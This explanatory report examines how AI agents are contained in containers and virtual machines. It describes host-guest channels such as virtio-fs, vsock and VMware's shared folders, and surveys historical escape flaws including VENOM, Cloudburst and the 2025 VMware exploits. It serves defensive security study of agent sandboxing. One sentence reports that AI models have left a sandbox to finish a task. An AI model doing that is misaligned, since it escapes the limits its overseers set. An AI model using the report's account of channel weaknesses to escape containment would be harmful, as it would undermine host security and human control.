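# Host-guest channels as the weak point in containing AI agents

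## How a contained agent and its host communicate

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model picks tools and runs them in a loop to reach a goal. The tools can read and write files, run commands and call services on the internet. Because any of these can do damage, people often run the agent, or at least the code it writes, inside an isolated environment. This environment is called the guest, and the computer and operating system that run it are the host. Isolation works if nothing that happens in the guest can harm the host.

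Threats to the host can come from more than clumsy code. In its engineering account *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists three sources of risk: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that does something nobody asked for, and an outsider who gets at the agent through its files, tools or network. Anthropic has seen its own models leave a sandbox to finish a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as classic operating-system security treats the user, as an untrusted actor whose requests another component has to check. Designers of guests likewise plan for a hostile guest even when they expect a helpful one.

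### What separates guest from host

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. To open a file or send a network packet, an ordinary program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call.

A container is an isolated group of processes that normally shares the host's kernel. The kernel gives these processes their own view of files, network and other processes, but it still handles every system call they make. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, notes that a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them.

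A virtual machine has its own kernel. Beneath it, a hypervisor uses special processor features to isolate virtual machines from each other and from the host. The usual hypervisor is KVM, which is part of Linux. According to Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, almost every large cloud provider outside Microsoft's Azure runs on it. A hypervisor provides little more than processor time and memory, but an operating system is normally built to use a disk, a network card and perhaps a screen as well. A program on the host called the virtual machine monitor, such as the long-established QEMU, sets up the virtual machine and supplies these devices. Much of QEMU's work is device emulation, in which host software imitates hardware closely enough for the guest's kernel to use it.

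A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, so that it starts fast and exposes little of the host. Firecracker is the standard example. *SideKernel* (2026), on a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, argues that the agent interacts with a stripped-down guest kernel, and that an attacker would have to get past the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. *SideKernel* accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but leaves open how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, which shares the host's kernel but has that kernel enforce a policy. The answer depends on which attacker one has in mind and how well the code is written.

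A virtual machine with only a processor and some memory can't hurt anyone unless the hypervisor has a flaw, but it also can't receive a project, or even the agent program, or return a result. A developer wants an agent to edit the files of a real project, download the packages it depends on, run the tests and return the changed files. Anthropic says that code Claude runs for its chat website sits in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers with no access to the user's files, which limits both the possible damage and what Claude can do. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine with access to files, commands and the network because, according to Anthropic, a coding agent has limited usefulness without them.

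Every one of those permissions needs a host-guest channel, meaning any path by which data or requests pass between guest and host.

### The main channels

A guest can store files on a virtual disk or in a folder shared with the host. A virtual disk is usually a file on the host that the virtual machine monitor presents to the guest as a drive. The guest's kernel keeps its own file system on it, and the host receives only requests for numbered blocks. This suits the guest's operating system, but host and guest can't safely use an ordinary file system on the same disk at the same time, so it is a poor way to work on a project from both sides. A shared folder solves that by working at the level of files. Virtio-fs is a virtual device that lets a guest use a host directory as if it were local. According to its design page, developers can edit a file on the host and see the change in the guest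 immediately, without rebuilding a disk image or copying files over a network. *Fs*, the manual page for the same feature in the virtual machine monitor crosvm, shows that a file the guest adds appears in the host's folder too. Claude Cowork's virtual machine and its host Mac shared a folder of the user's choosing in this way.

A network link usually consists of a virtual network card joined to a virtual switch on the host. The guest needs it to get software packages and documentation, and often to reach the language model, which usually runs on someone else's servers. Since few agents need the whole internet, operators often add an egress filter, which limits the outside destinations the guest can reach. Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox configuration*, the manual for a disposable desktop that runs inside Windows, warns that networking can also expose an organisation's internal network to untrusted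 programs.

Display and clipboard channels serve the person at the screen and agents that operate graphical programs. The host draws the guest's display, sometimes using a shared graphics processor, and copy and paste can move text or files between host and guest. Users accept many of these conveniences without thinking about it. Windows Sandbox, for example, turns on networking, clipboard, microphone and shared graphics by default, but leaves the webcam and printers off. Any folder the user maps into the sandbox is writable unless they make it read-only. Microsoft notes that sharing the graphics processor can increase the attack surface, which is all the code and functions that an untrusted party can reach.

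Vsock is a simpler channel, a socket that links guest and host directly. Linux man-pages' *vsock(7)* describes its users as guest agents (helper programs inside the guest, not AI agents) and hypervisor services that need a connection independent of the guest's network settings. An address consists of a number for the machine and a port number for the service. A tool on the host can use vsock to send a command to a helper program in the guest and collect the output, even if the guest has no network card. *Tracekit Box* lists as an advantage that the host can choose exactly which channels to offer the guest. This control is useful for limiting which services the guest can reach, but a single service may still allow the guest to do a great deal.

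The last channel is the control interface, which starts and stops the guest, attaches its disks and folders, and often sends commands to programs inside it. QEMU's *Security* chapter explains that many commands in its control interface, the monitor console, make QEMU open files on the host or start other host programs. It therefore advises treating access to the console as equal to access to the user account that runs QEMU, unless some other mechanism confines QEMU. Only a trusted management program should have access to the console. The guest normally has no reason to use it, unlike a shared folder, which is meant for the guest's use.

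### A guest reads one file

Suppose an agent in a Linux guest tries to read a text file in a host folder shared through virtio-fs. KVM is the hypervisor and QEMU is the virtual machine monitor. A separate host program, virtiofsd, serves the files.

Guest and host talk through virtio, a standard for virtual devices in which the two sides exchange requests through shared memory. In OASIS's *virtio v1.3*, the text that this standards body publishes, each device has a "driver", which is software in the guest, and a "device", which here is software on the host. Between them lie one or more virtqueues. In the older and simpler layout, a virtqueue has three parts, all in the guest's memory:

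- The descriptor table lists buffers. Each entry holds a memory address, a length, a mark for whether the host may write there, and optionally the number of the next entry, so that several can form a chain.
- The available ring is where the driver lists chains that are ready for the host. Only the driver writes to it.
- The used ring is where the host lists chains it has finished with. Only the host writes to it.

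The read then goes as follows.

1. The agent's program asks the guest's kernel for the file. The kernel looks up the file's name in the shared folder and opens it. Each of these is a request to the host along the same route as the read itself, and the host answers with numbers that stand for the file from then on.
2. The guest's kernel writes a read request in the format of FUSE, a Linux protocol for file systems that run as ordinary programs. As Linux kernel documentation's *virtiofs* (2019) puts it, the guest is the FUSE client and the host is the FUSE server. The request contains a header with the type of operation and the identity of the user, then the number of the open file, a starting position and the amount of data wanted. Behind it the kernel leaves empty space for the reply.
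3. The driver describes these buffers in the descriptor table, enters the head of the chain in the available ring and advances a counter. From that moment the host may read the request. The driver then sends a notification.
4. KVM passes the notification on to virtiofsd. QEMU set up this connection when the guest started, but it handles little of the traffic. A developer's post, *virtio-fs has landed in QEMU 5.0!* (2020), explains that file requests go directly to virtiofsd without passing through the QEMU process.
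5. The file server follows the chain, translates the guest's memory addresses into its own, works out what the request means and makes a system call to the host's kernel.
6. The host's kernel finds the data, in memory or on the disk, and gives it to virtiofsd.
7. The file server copies the data into the reply space, records in the used ring how many bytes it wrote and notifies the guest, whose kernel gives the text to the agent.

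Several components interpreted data that the guest chose. The first was the guest's own kernel, which doesn't protect the host because anyone with guest root (full administrative control inside the guest) can change it. KVM had to recognise the notification and little else. QEMU processed the guest's settings for the device during start-up. The file server, virtiofsd, interpreted by far the most: counters, addresses, lengths, the links of the chain, the type of request, the file's name and number, the position, the size and the user's identity. It then passed the name, position and size to the host's kernel and its file-system code. *SideKernel* describes the host's kernel as out of the agent's reach, which is true for direct system calls. But in a guest with a shared folder, some data the guest chooses still reaches that kernel through the file server.

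The virtio-fs device can optionally map a file's contents into a region of memory that the guest reads directly, without a request for each read. Setting up the mapping requires virtiofsd to work with QEMU, which makes QEMU part of the file-sharing path again.

The file server is hard to secure because the guest it serves may be hostile. OASIS forbids the driver to build a chain that loops or is longer than the queue, but the driver is guest software and a hostile guest can ignore the rule, so host code has to check for itself. Existing FUSE file systems trust their client because it is the kernel of the same machine and already controls everything. With virtio-fs the client is an untrusted guest, so the project's developers had to harden the server. OASIS also acknowledges that the device has no secure way to tell the guest's users apart, so the device accepts whatever identity the driver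 sends. File permissions inside the shared folder therefore do little to restrain guest root unless the host adds its own mapping of users.

The damage a fault in virtiofsd could do depends partly on its privileges. According to its documentation, the program must start as the host's administrator, or as a simulated administrator with authority over a limited set of users. It then gives up most of its privileges and restricts its own system calls, but keeps the power to override file permissions, change a file's owner and create device files. A large part of the case for running virtiofsd as a separate process is that an operator can confine it separately. This separation is limited because QEMU shares memory with such helper processes and its developers do not consider the division between them a security boundary.

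### Three kinds of failure

An agent's containment can fail without an escape, which QEMU's developers define as guest code gaining control of execution on the host. For example, an agent can send out a private file through a permitted connection without taking control of anything on the host. Three kinds of failure cover both escapes and leaks like this one.

An implementation fault is a bug in the code that serves a channel. For example, a library's self-service desk might freeze when a borrower types a forty-digit card number that the programmer never expected. Similarly, an emulated device in a virtual machine might mishandle an odd request. The developer can patch the bug, but the damage it does beforehand depends on what the faulty program can access. QEMU's developers say that the monitor should ideally have access only to what the guest already has, so that an attacker gains nothing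 by breaking into it. They concede that this is impossible, since QEMU needs to make host system calls that no guest should be allowed to make.

A channel has excess authority when it works as built but permits more than its purpose requires. For example, a sandbox may only need to read a folder but be able to write to it because nobody changed the default. A patch won't help; somebody has to decide what the channel is for and remove any permissions beyond that.

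Misplaced trust in output occurs when a host program acts on something the guest wrote as if it came from a trusted source. For a shared folder, OASIS describes a version involving special files, such as programs marked to run with their owner's privileges. If one machine can place such a file where others will use it, ordinary users on those other machines may gain rights they should not have. To prevent this, the receiving machine can ignore special files, or the device can refuse to create them. This kind of failure is easy to overlook because the boundary works as intended, and a program on the trusted side brings the dangerous content across it. Coding agents make it more likely because they produce files that people intend to run.

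### Channels first, or the kernel first

Isolation may fail more often at the channels between guest and host than in the machinery that keeps them apart. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company reports that, across its products, the hypervisor and two established layers for confining ordinary processes and containers have been dependable, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's experience of its own products, and Anthropic itself favours a different explanation, that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself because attackers have not had long to test it. If so, channels fail because they are new, and an old, heavily used channel should hold up well.

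Even in the mainframe era, according to *Virtualization* (2007), virtual machines had a reputation as unfit for sensitive data, mainly because of the way IBM's VM/370 system handled input and output. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, illustrates escapes with memory errors in QEMU's emulated display and network cards. The survey classes these errors as hypervisor weaknesses because it uses "hypervisor" and "virtual machine monitor" interchangeably. If the two terms are kept distinct, both errors are in device emulation, which is part of the code that implements the host-guest channel.

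If "channel" meant anything a guest can touch, every escape would go through one, and the claim that channels are the weak point would be true by definition. This report therefore excludes the processor and memory functions of a hypervisor, which any guest uses even with no devices attached, and the ordinary system calls of a container.

The hypervisor or a shared kernel could instead fail first. In 2021 Wilhelm published a full escape through a flaw in KVM's code for AMD processors, which the Linux developers patched that March. To his knowledge, it was the first public account of a KVM escape that did not rely on bugs in programs such as QEMU. It shows that the hypervisor can fail on its own, but also suggests that earlier published KVM escapes all needed a fault in the surrounding software.

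A more serious case is Januscape, a KVM flaw disclosed on July 6, 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* describes it as a use-after-free, an error in which a program goes on using memory it has already released, in the code that keeps track of guest memory. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the attacker needs root access in the guest and a host that exposes nested virtualization, the ability to run virtual machines inside the guest. The preconditions don't include a shared folder, network link or other device. The university says an attacker can take full control of the host or crash it, while Red Hat calls code execution a potential outcome. Ubuntu, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, confirmed a public demonstration that crashes the host and mentioned reports of a complete exploit. The fix is a corrected kernel on the host, and turning off nested virtualization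 works in the meantime.

The case that the weak point is something other than the channel is stronger for containers, because their boundary is the kernel they share with the host. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) warned on April 30 of a flaw that lets an ordinary local user tamper with the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which the host and all its containers share. It urged operators of container hosts to patch as soon as possible. InfoQ (2026) reported that a security specialist at Bugcrowd, which runs bug-hunting programmes, counted AI agent sandboxes built on containers among the three most exposed kinds of system. A related flaw, Dirty Frag, followed on May 7.

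Copy Fail had been in Linux since 2017, and Januscape for sixteen years. Both vulnerabilities were in some of the most heavily used code in the world, so years of exposure to attackers are weaker evidence that the old layers are safe.

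## VMware's shared folders, clipboard and guest services, 2008 to 2025

VMware has sold virtual machines for desktop computers since 1999. It had repaired a flaw in its shared folders by 2007, and more repairs to its host-guest channels followed in 2008, 2025 and 2026. This record suggests that newness is not the main reason such channels fail.

VMware's desktop products are Workstation and the simpler Workstation Player for Windows and Linux, and Fusion for the Mac. All three run as programs on an ordinary operating system. The server product, ESXi (earlier versions were called ESX), runs directly on the hardware.

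### Why a desktop virtual machine has so many channels

Some people use a desktop virtual machine to run a Windows program on a Mac or to test software on another operating system, and they want the guest to feel like part of the computer. Others buy the same product to open things they don't trust, and they want the guest kept separate from the computer.

Without extra features, the guest is like a second computer shown in a window. Users have to copy files over a network and can't paste text from one side to the other. Shared folders, drag-and-drop and a common clipboard remove these limits. *Path Traversal Vulnerability in VMware's Shared Folders Implementation* (2008), by the security company Core Security, explains that VMware added such features to help people work across the two systems.

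Host software can imitate a simple graphics card, but this is slow because the host has to work out every change to the picture itself. With accelerated graphics, a driver in the guest sends drawing commands to a virtual card, and the host carries them out, often on its real graphics processor. This makes the picture move smoothly, but the host has to interpret a much richer set of commands from the guest.

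Most of these features depend on VMware Tools, which Virtualization Howto's *VMware Tools Vulnerability VMSA-2025-0005* (2025) describes as a set of utilities that the user installs in the guest's operating system. On the host, each running virtual machine has its own VMX process, which performs many of the functions of a virtual machine monitor. The security company Huntress says in *The Great VM Escape* that this process handles the clipboard, drag-and-drop and communication with VMware Tools, along with devices that don't need to be fast.

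The two sides have more than one way to talk:

- The oldest-looking route is a numbered hardware port. On a physical machine nothing is connected to it. In a VMware guest, the hypervisor intercepts any attempt to use the port and treats it as a message to the host. VMware apparently calls this the "backdoor", though it is an ordinary part of the product. The clipboard, drag-and-drop and automatic resizing of the screen depend on it.
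- The Virtual Machine Communication Interface, or VMCI, is a faster virtual device that links a guest with its host, and guests on the same host with each other. VMware's version of vsock runs over it.
- The Host-Guest File System, or HGFS, is the file-sharing service. It provides shared folders and also lets a user drag a file from the desktop into the guest's window.

When someone copies text in the guest and pastes it on the host, VMware Tools sends the text to the VMX process, which has to parse it before the host's clipboard can receive it. As with virtio-fs, the host has to check the data, because a hostile guest can replace VMware Tools.

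### A shared folder that opened the whole disk

A shared folder is meant to give the guest access only to a folder the user chose on the host. The guest requests files by path, and the host must check that each path stays inside that folder. In October 2007 Core Security told VMware that this check didn't work on Windows hosts. The flaw, CVE-2008-0923, let a guest read and write any part of the host's file system, including system files.

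The flaw was a fairly simple implementation fault. VMware's software checked the path before converting it to another text encoding, so a path could pass the check and then mean something different when the host used it. VMware had fixed an earlier flaw in the same code by making the conversion stricter, but still ran the check first. Core Security's researchers found this flaw while studying the earlier one. They had suspected the fix was wrong before they could prove it, because a check should come after all conversions.

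VMware turned on shared folders by default in every product that had the feature. An attack probably also required the user to have shared at least one folder. Core Security believed the flaw was harmless otherwise but said it wouldn't be surprised if somebody found a way around that condition. Root access in the guest isn't listed as a requirement, and VMware's notice, *Several critical security vulnerabilities have been addressed in the newest releases* (2008), refers only to a program running in the guest.

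Core Security published its findings on February 25, 2008. VMware released a notice and corrected versions in mid-March, five months after the first report. Until then, the remedy was to turn shared folders off. For people who needed them, Core Security suggested making the folders read-only, or monitoring and restricting file access on the host. Read-only sharing was presumably a partial remedy, since the flaw allowed files to be read as well as written.

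Route Fifty's *VMware vulnerability allows users to escape virtual environment* (2008) reported that the company's technology chief, Iván Arce, called the flaw a wake-up call. He said that organisations often adopt virtual machines because they assume isolation will make them safer. Anyone who had set up a guest for untrusted software and shared one folder with it for convenience had given that software a route to the host's whole disk.

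VMware reassured its server customers that ESX was unaffected, partly because it had no shared folders. This is good evidence that the shared-folder channel was the problem.

### The screen and the mouse

A year later, on April 10, 2009, VMware published *VMSA-2009-0006*, which disclosed a critical flaw in the virtual machine's display function that might let a guest run code on the host. Vulners, a database of security flaws, connects the flaw, CVE-2009-1244, with the name Cloudburst. This flaw affected the server products ESX and ESXi as well as the desktop products, since a virtual server usually has a virtual screen even if nobody looks at it.

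VMware gave no details of the fault. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2009-1244 Detail*, calls it "unspecified" and says that guest users could exploit it, but does not mention administrator rights. Neither account shows whether the fault was in accelerated graphics or in simpler drawing code. VMware did not name any optional setting that had to be on, and an ordinary virtual machine has a display by default. VMware listed no workaround, so customers had to install corrected versions. It had released most of the desktop versions on April 1, nine days before it explained what they fixed.

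The drag-and-drop flaw of 2016 was revealed at PwnFest, a hacking contest in South Korea. VMware credited Qinghao Tang and Xinlei Ying of the 360 Marvel Team and a researcher known as lokihardt. *CVE-2016-7461 code execution flaw affects VMware Workstation* (Paganini, 2016) reports that the prize was $150,000. *VMSA-2016-0019* (VMware, 2016) describes an out-of-bounds memory access, meaning that the software used memory outside the area set aside for the task. This could allow a guest to run code on the host's operating system. The current copy of the notice is dated November 11, but its change log and VMware's original posting give November 13, the day the corrected versions came out.

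MITRE's *CVE-2016-7461* refers simply to users of the guest, so again there was no stated need for guest root. VMware didn't state whether drag-and-drop was on by default, but its workaround was to turn it off, which suggests that it was. Customers had to turn off copy-and-paste as well. The two features probably share some code, so disabling only one wouldn't have helped. Workstation Player didn't offer this workaround, so its users had to update.

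The flaw did not affect ESXi. The day after the repair, Santander Pelaez (2016) wrote in *CVE-2016-7461*, for the SANS Internet Storm Center, that the Center, which tracks attacks, had seen nobody exploiting the flaw. A contest rewards people for showing that an escape is possible and gives the vendor a chance to repair the flaw, but its results are weak evidence of how often criminals or spies escape from virtual machines.

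### Three flaws in use before the repair

There is much better evidence of real attacks for the three flaws that Broadcom, VMware's owner since 2023, disclosed on March 4, 2025. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had reported them. They were in different places, as Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) sets out:

| Flaw | Component | Kind of fault | Needed beforehand | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
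| CVE-2025-22224 | VMCI, in ESXi and Workstation | Data could change between the check and its use, leading to a write outside the proper memory | Administrator rights in the guest | Code runs on the host as the VMX process |
| CVE-2025-22226 | HGFS, in ESXi, Workstation and Fusion | Read outside the proper memory | Administrator rights in the guest | The guest learns some of the contents of the VMX process's memory |
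| CVE-2025-22225 | ESXi | Write to a memory location of the attacker's choosing | Control of the VMX process | The attacker changes the host kernel's memory and leaves the process's sandbox |

The first two flaws were in host-guest channels, one for communication and the other for file sharing. The third, CVE-2025-22225, was in the sandbox around the VMX process on ESXi. An attacker who takes over that process still has to escape the sandbox to control the whole host, so a guest could not exploit this flaw directly.

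This is mixed evidence for the idea that channels are the weak point. The way in was through channels, but taking over an ESXi host also required the sandbox behind them to fail. The sandbox was still worth having, because without the third flaw, the first could have given an attacker only the VMX process and whatever that process was allowed to access.

All three were implementation faults, and Broadcom's only remedy was corrected versions. It named no feature that customers could turn off instead, and it did not say whether file sharing had to be in use for the HGFS flaw to matter. ESXi's presence in that row of the table is striking because in 2008 the server product had no shared folders and so was safe from the shared-folder flaw. By 2025 it contained flawed HGFS code.

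Unlike the earlier flaws, those in the first two rows required administrator rights in the guest. That is a real obstacle for an attacker who has broken into only one program on a virtual server. But an AI agent already has those rights if its owner lets it run as administrator because they consider the guest disposable.

Broadcom said it had information suggesting that attackers had already exploited all three flaws. On the same day CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added them to its catalogue of known exploited flaws, and federal agencies had until March 25 to install the patches, according to The Record. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-005* (2025), from the team that protects the European Union's institutions, also reported exploitation, apparently relying on Broadcom's statement.

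None of them described an attack. Huntress described one after responding to an intrusion in December 2025. The attackers had entered through a company's remote-access system, obtained a powerful administrator account, and then brought in a toolkit for escaping from VMware guests. Huntress stopped them and thinks the attack might otherwise have ended in ransomware. Based on the toolkit's behaviour, Huntress had only moderate confidence that it used these three flaws. Traces in the files suggested that someone had built the toolkit more than a year before Broadcom's disclosure.

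The toolkit supported 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1, which dates from 2012, to version 8.0. If Huntress is right about the flaws, at least some of them had probably been in VMware's products for more than a decade, in code that a great many businesses depended on. Flaws that old would be evidence against the idea that channels fail because attackers haven't had time to test them. Attackers may have had plenty of time and kept quiet about what they found.

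In a second case, in February 2026, the security company CrowdStrike saw intruders break into a web server at a telecommunications provider in Southeast Asia and escape from its virtual machine to the ESXi host, probably using the same three flaws. The intruders left malware called VSOCKpuppet on the host and sent it commands over vsock. Singapore's communications regulator passed on CrowdStrike's findings in *Espionage campaign delivers VSOCKpuppet malware to Telco in Southeast Asia* (2026). Huntress had found malware of the same name in its own case and pointed out that firewalls and network monitoring can't detect vsock traffic.

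CISA confirmed in February 2026 that ransomware attackers were using CVE-2025-22225. Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers* noted that the catalogue still listed ransomware use of the other two flaws as "Unknown". It also complained that CISA is often slow to update these labels, so "Unknown" doesn't rule out ransomware use. CVE-2025-22225 is useful only to someone who already controls the VMX process, so the attackers must have gained that control first, either through CVE-2025-22224 or through a different flaw.

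Many customers were also slow to install the fix. On January 8, 2026, ten months after its release, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for insecure systems, counted more than 30,000 exposed ESXi servers that could still be vulnerable to CVE-2025-22224, according to SecurityWeek.

### Life without the features

Without the clipboard and drag-and-drop, a desktop user has to retype passwords, error messages and web addresses or send them some other way. Losing shared folders is worse for anyone who edits a project on the host and runs it in the guest, because every change has to be copied across and the two versions can end up different. Without accelerated graphics, graphics-heavy programs become slow, and some may not run at all. VMware understandably repaired these features instead of removing them. They are much of the product's value to customers who want two operating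 systems on one desk, and a customer who never opens anything suspicious may see no benefit in losing them.

The security gain from turning off a feature also depends on what replaces it. A user who gives up shared folders may copy files over the virtual network instead. On September 3, 2026, Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0007* (2026) announced fixes for two flaws in Workstation and Fusion. One was in HGFS and could let a guest administrator run code as the VMX process. The other was in a type of virtual network card and could let a guest administrator run code on the host. The network card flaw was rated more severe, at 9.3 out of 10 against 8.1 for the HGFS flaw. Neither had a workaround. Broadcom had already fixed a VMCI flaw and another flaw in the same type of network card in 2025.

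The latest batch, on November 24, 2026, contained 23 flaws in VMware products. Security NEXT's *「ESX」「vCenter」などVMware製品に23件の脆弱性* (2026) reported one in the virtual USB controller, another host-guest channel, which ESX, Workstation and Fusion share. Several others, including one of the most severe, were in vCenter, the program that administrators use to manage many hosts. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0011* (2026) explains that exploiting that severe flaw requires network access to vCenter. A guest could therefore reach it only with a route to the management network, and with that route it might not need to escape through a virtual device.

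A coding agent that works through text commands doesn't need most of the features VMware built for desktop users, such as drag-and-drop, a shared clipboard and fast graphics. Its owner loses almost nothing by turning these off. Turning off a feature of this kind fully closed the 2008 vulnerability, and it closed the 2016 one for everyone except users of Workstation Player. For the 2009 and 2025 vulnerabilities, VMware and Broadcom listed no setting that would have helped.

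## The virtual floppy drive flaw in QEMU, 2015

Turning off an unused feature protects the host only if the code behind it is also removed. In May 2015, the owners of many virtual machines learned that guests without a floppy drive could still reach QEMU's code for one, and that this code had a serious flaw.

Jason Geffner, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, found the flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller, the chip that operated the floppy drives of old PCs. CrowdStrike named the flaw VENOM (catalogue number CVE-2015-3456). In *VENOM*, his public notice of May 13, Geffner (2015) warned that an attacker might get from one guest to the host, to every other virtual machine on that host, and then to neighbouring systems.

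The flaw was an ordinary buffer overflow. According to Xen Project's *Privilege escalation via emulated floppy disk drive* (2015), the code did not properly check that it stayed inside an array, so a guest could write past the end of the memory set aside for it and then take over the QEMU process on the host. Red Hat's *VENOM* adds that the attacker needed administrator rights in the guest. Matousek (2015), in *VENOM, don't get bitten*, says that at worst the attacker could escape with root rights on the host, presumably where QEMU ran as root. A corrected version of QEMU fixed the flaw.

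### Eleven years in other people's products

The flaw had been in QEMU since 2004, according to CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability* (2015). Other projects had reused QEMU's open-source device code, so the flaw also affected the Xen hypervisor, systems that paired KVM with QEMU, and the desktop product VirtualBox. It did not affect VMware's products, Microsoft's Hyper-V or the emulator Bochs, according to eWEEK's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk*.

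CrowdStrike also pointed out that VENOM affected security appliances that open suspicious files in a virtual machine to see what they do. These appliances often run the files with administrator rights, which an attacker needed to exploit VENOM.

The repair was slow to organise because several products shared the flawed code. CrowdStrike contacted QEMU's maintainers first, then Xen, VirtualBox and operating system vendors, and spent weeks coordinating the repair before the announcement. Xen's users had one other defence, a "stubdomain", which runs QEMU in its own small virtual machine so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. But the Xen Project told public cloud providers not to switch stubdomains on before the announcement, because guests might notice the change and guess that something was wrong.

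### A drive that was hard to remove

Matousek, writing for Red Hat, explained that a virtual machine was exposed to the flaw even if its administrator had never asked for a floppy drive. Both of the PC designs that QEMU imitated included an old type of connection for slow devices, and the floppy controller came with it. Leaving out the drive did not remove the controller, just as unplugging the drive from a real PC leaves its controller on the motherboard.

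Xen tried to disable the floppy drive by default. CentOS's *Xen Security Advisory 133 (CVE-2015-3456)* (2015) explains that a separate bug in QEMU left the drive only partly disabled, so an attacker could still use the flaw. iTnews' *Venom vulnerability poisons Xen hypervisor* blamed that second bug on Xen. CentOS was distributing the fix, so its account is probably more reliable. Either way, the configuration file did not reliably show what the guest could reach. In 2008, by contrast, turning off shared folders did close the hole for VMware's customers.

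There is no sign that anyone used VENOM to attack a real system before the flaw was patched. CrowdStrike said the patches came first, and iTnews knew of no reports of exploitation. Matousek believed that a guest could use the flaw to run code on the host but had not seen a working demonstration. VENOM is therefore weaker evidence of practical danger than the VMware flaws of 2025, which attackers used.

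The floppy drive flaw wasn't the first of its type. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2015), a reply to Geffner's notice sent on the day of the announcement, passed on a complaint from the researcher Nelson Elhage, who had broken out of KVM through obsolete QEMU hardware in 2011. Solar Designer thought that Tavis Ormandy of Google had found such flaws first, in 2007, in an old virtual graphics card and an old virtual network card.

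### Why QEMU keeps old hardware

People use QEMU to run current Linux servers, operating systems from the 1990s, and software for processors they don't own. Each of these needs particular hardware. If QEMU's developers remove an old device, virtual machines that depend on it stop working, while other users notice no difference.

Some old devices are harder to remove than the floppy drive. In slides on Bunker-V, a research design for cloud computing, Microsoft (2010) listed the floppy drive, mouse and serial port as devices a cloud guest could do without. The guest didn't need the keyboard controller or an old timer chip for its work either, but ordinary operating systems wouldn't start without them. Its work required only devices such as storage and the network card.

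The code for these devices is hard to make safe. A device receives a long series of requests and has to keep track of earlier ones. The real chip mostly received requests from drivers written to work with it, whereas a hostile guest can send anything in any order. OpenStack's *Hardening the virtualization layers*, a guide for private cloud operators, describes much of QEMU's code as low-level work that most developers find hard to understand, made harder by the quirks of the old hardware.

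Little-used devices probably also get less testing. Every guest uses its virtual processor all the time, so an ordinary mistake there is likely to show up quickly. By 2015 hardly anyone was using a virtual floppy drive, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed for years.

### Where the flaws are

Ormandy's 2007 study is the earliest evidence on whether VENOM was typical. He tested how virtual machine products handled irregular device requests and processor instructions. He reported in his own summary, Google's *On virtualisation* (2007), that most of the attacks he identified involved flaws in emulated devices, such as display code that moved rectangles around the screen without checking their measurements.

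The summary has no totals and no breakdown by product, so a reader can't tell whether several of the findings were one mistake that several products had copied. And "most" covers only the flaws that one skilled person found with the tests he chose, so most of the flaws that exist may be elsewhere.

A proper count came six years later. Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013), in *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, collected every public report of a flaw in Xen or KVM up to July 15, 2012, from four databases. They removed duplicates and assigned each flaw to one of eleven functions. They left out VMware and Hyper-V because too little was public about how those products worked inside. Grouping their eleven functions into four gives this:

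| Where the flaw was | Xen | KVM |
|---|---|---|
| Device emulation, including virtual devices designed for guests | 20 (33.9%) | 15 (39.5%) |
| Processor and memory handling, including direct requests to the hypervisor | 16 (27.1%) | 16 (42.1%) |
| Interrupts and timers | 2 (3.4%) | 4 (10.5%) |
| Management tools and add-ons | 21 (35.6%) | 3 (7.9%) |
| Total | 59 | 38 |

This is less one-sided than Ormandy's summary. Device emulation was a large source of flaws in both systems but far from a majority, and in KVM, processor and memory handling had one more flaw than device emulation did. These findings count against the expectation that nearly all flaws are in the channels.

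The result depends a good deal on what one counts, though. Many flaws in management tools were open to attackers on the network and did not involve a guest. Interrupt controllers and timers are emulated hardware, even if an operating system can hardly run without them. Leaving out management tools and add-ons, and counting interrupt controllers and timers as devices, raises the device share to 58% for Xen and 54% for KVM. *Delusional Boot*, by Nguyen, Raj and colleagues, put the share at more than half in 2012. It may have used a similarly narrow count, which would explain the difference.

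Counting flaws also gives a crash the same weight as a full escape. Perez-Botero and colleagues argued that flaws in the code for switching from guest to hypervisor rarely did more than crash something, because that code handles simple data of fixed size. Device code has richer data structures, which give an attacker more to work with. In their example, Elhage's 2011 escape, QEMU would unplug virtual devices that it wasn't designed to unplug. Some of them left data behind in memory, which an attacker could use to run code.

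That argument works better for 2013 than for 2026. Januscape was in KVM's memory handling, and it may let a guest take over the whole host. Hypervisor flaws also aren't always found sooner. Wilhelm found his KVM flaw about five months after it became exploitable, so most real systems never had it, but Januscape lasted sixteen years, compared with eleven for VENOM.

### Devices inside the hypervisor

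KVM itself emulates some hardware, which makes the line between device and hypervisor harder to draw. Bonzini (2014), in *The security state of KVM*, reported on a talk by Andrew Honig, whose team at Google had found nine flaws in KVM, most of them in device emulation. In one case, the code for an interrupt controller contained a check on an array, but normal builds left it out, so a guest could read the host's memory. The mistake resembles VENOM's, but it was in the host's kernel.

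The flaw was in QEMU, which runs as an ordinary process, so an administrator can restrict which files it may open and which system calls it may make. Matousek thought such limits might have reduced the damage from VENOM. The kernel has no comparable limits. Bonzini, who maintains the kernel's hypervisor, KVM, therefore considered KVM a much more interesting target than QEMU, even though QEMU receives most of what a hostile guest sends.

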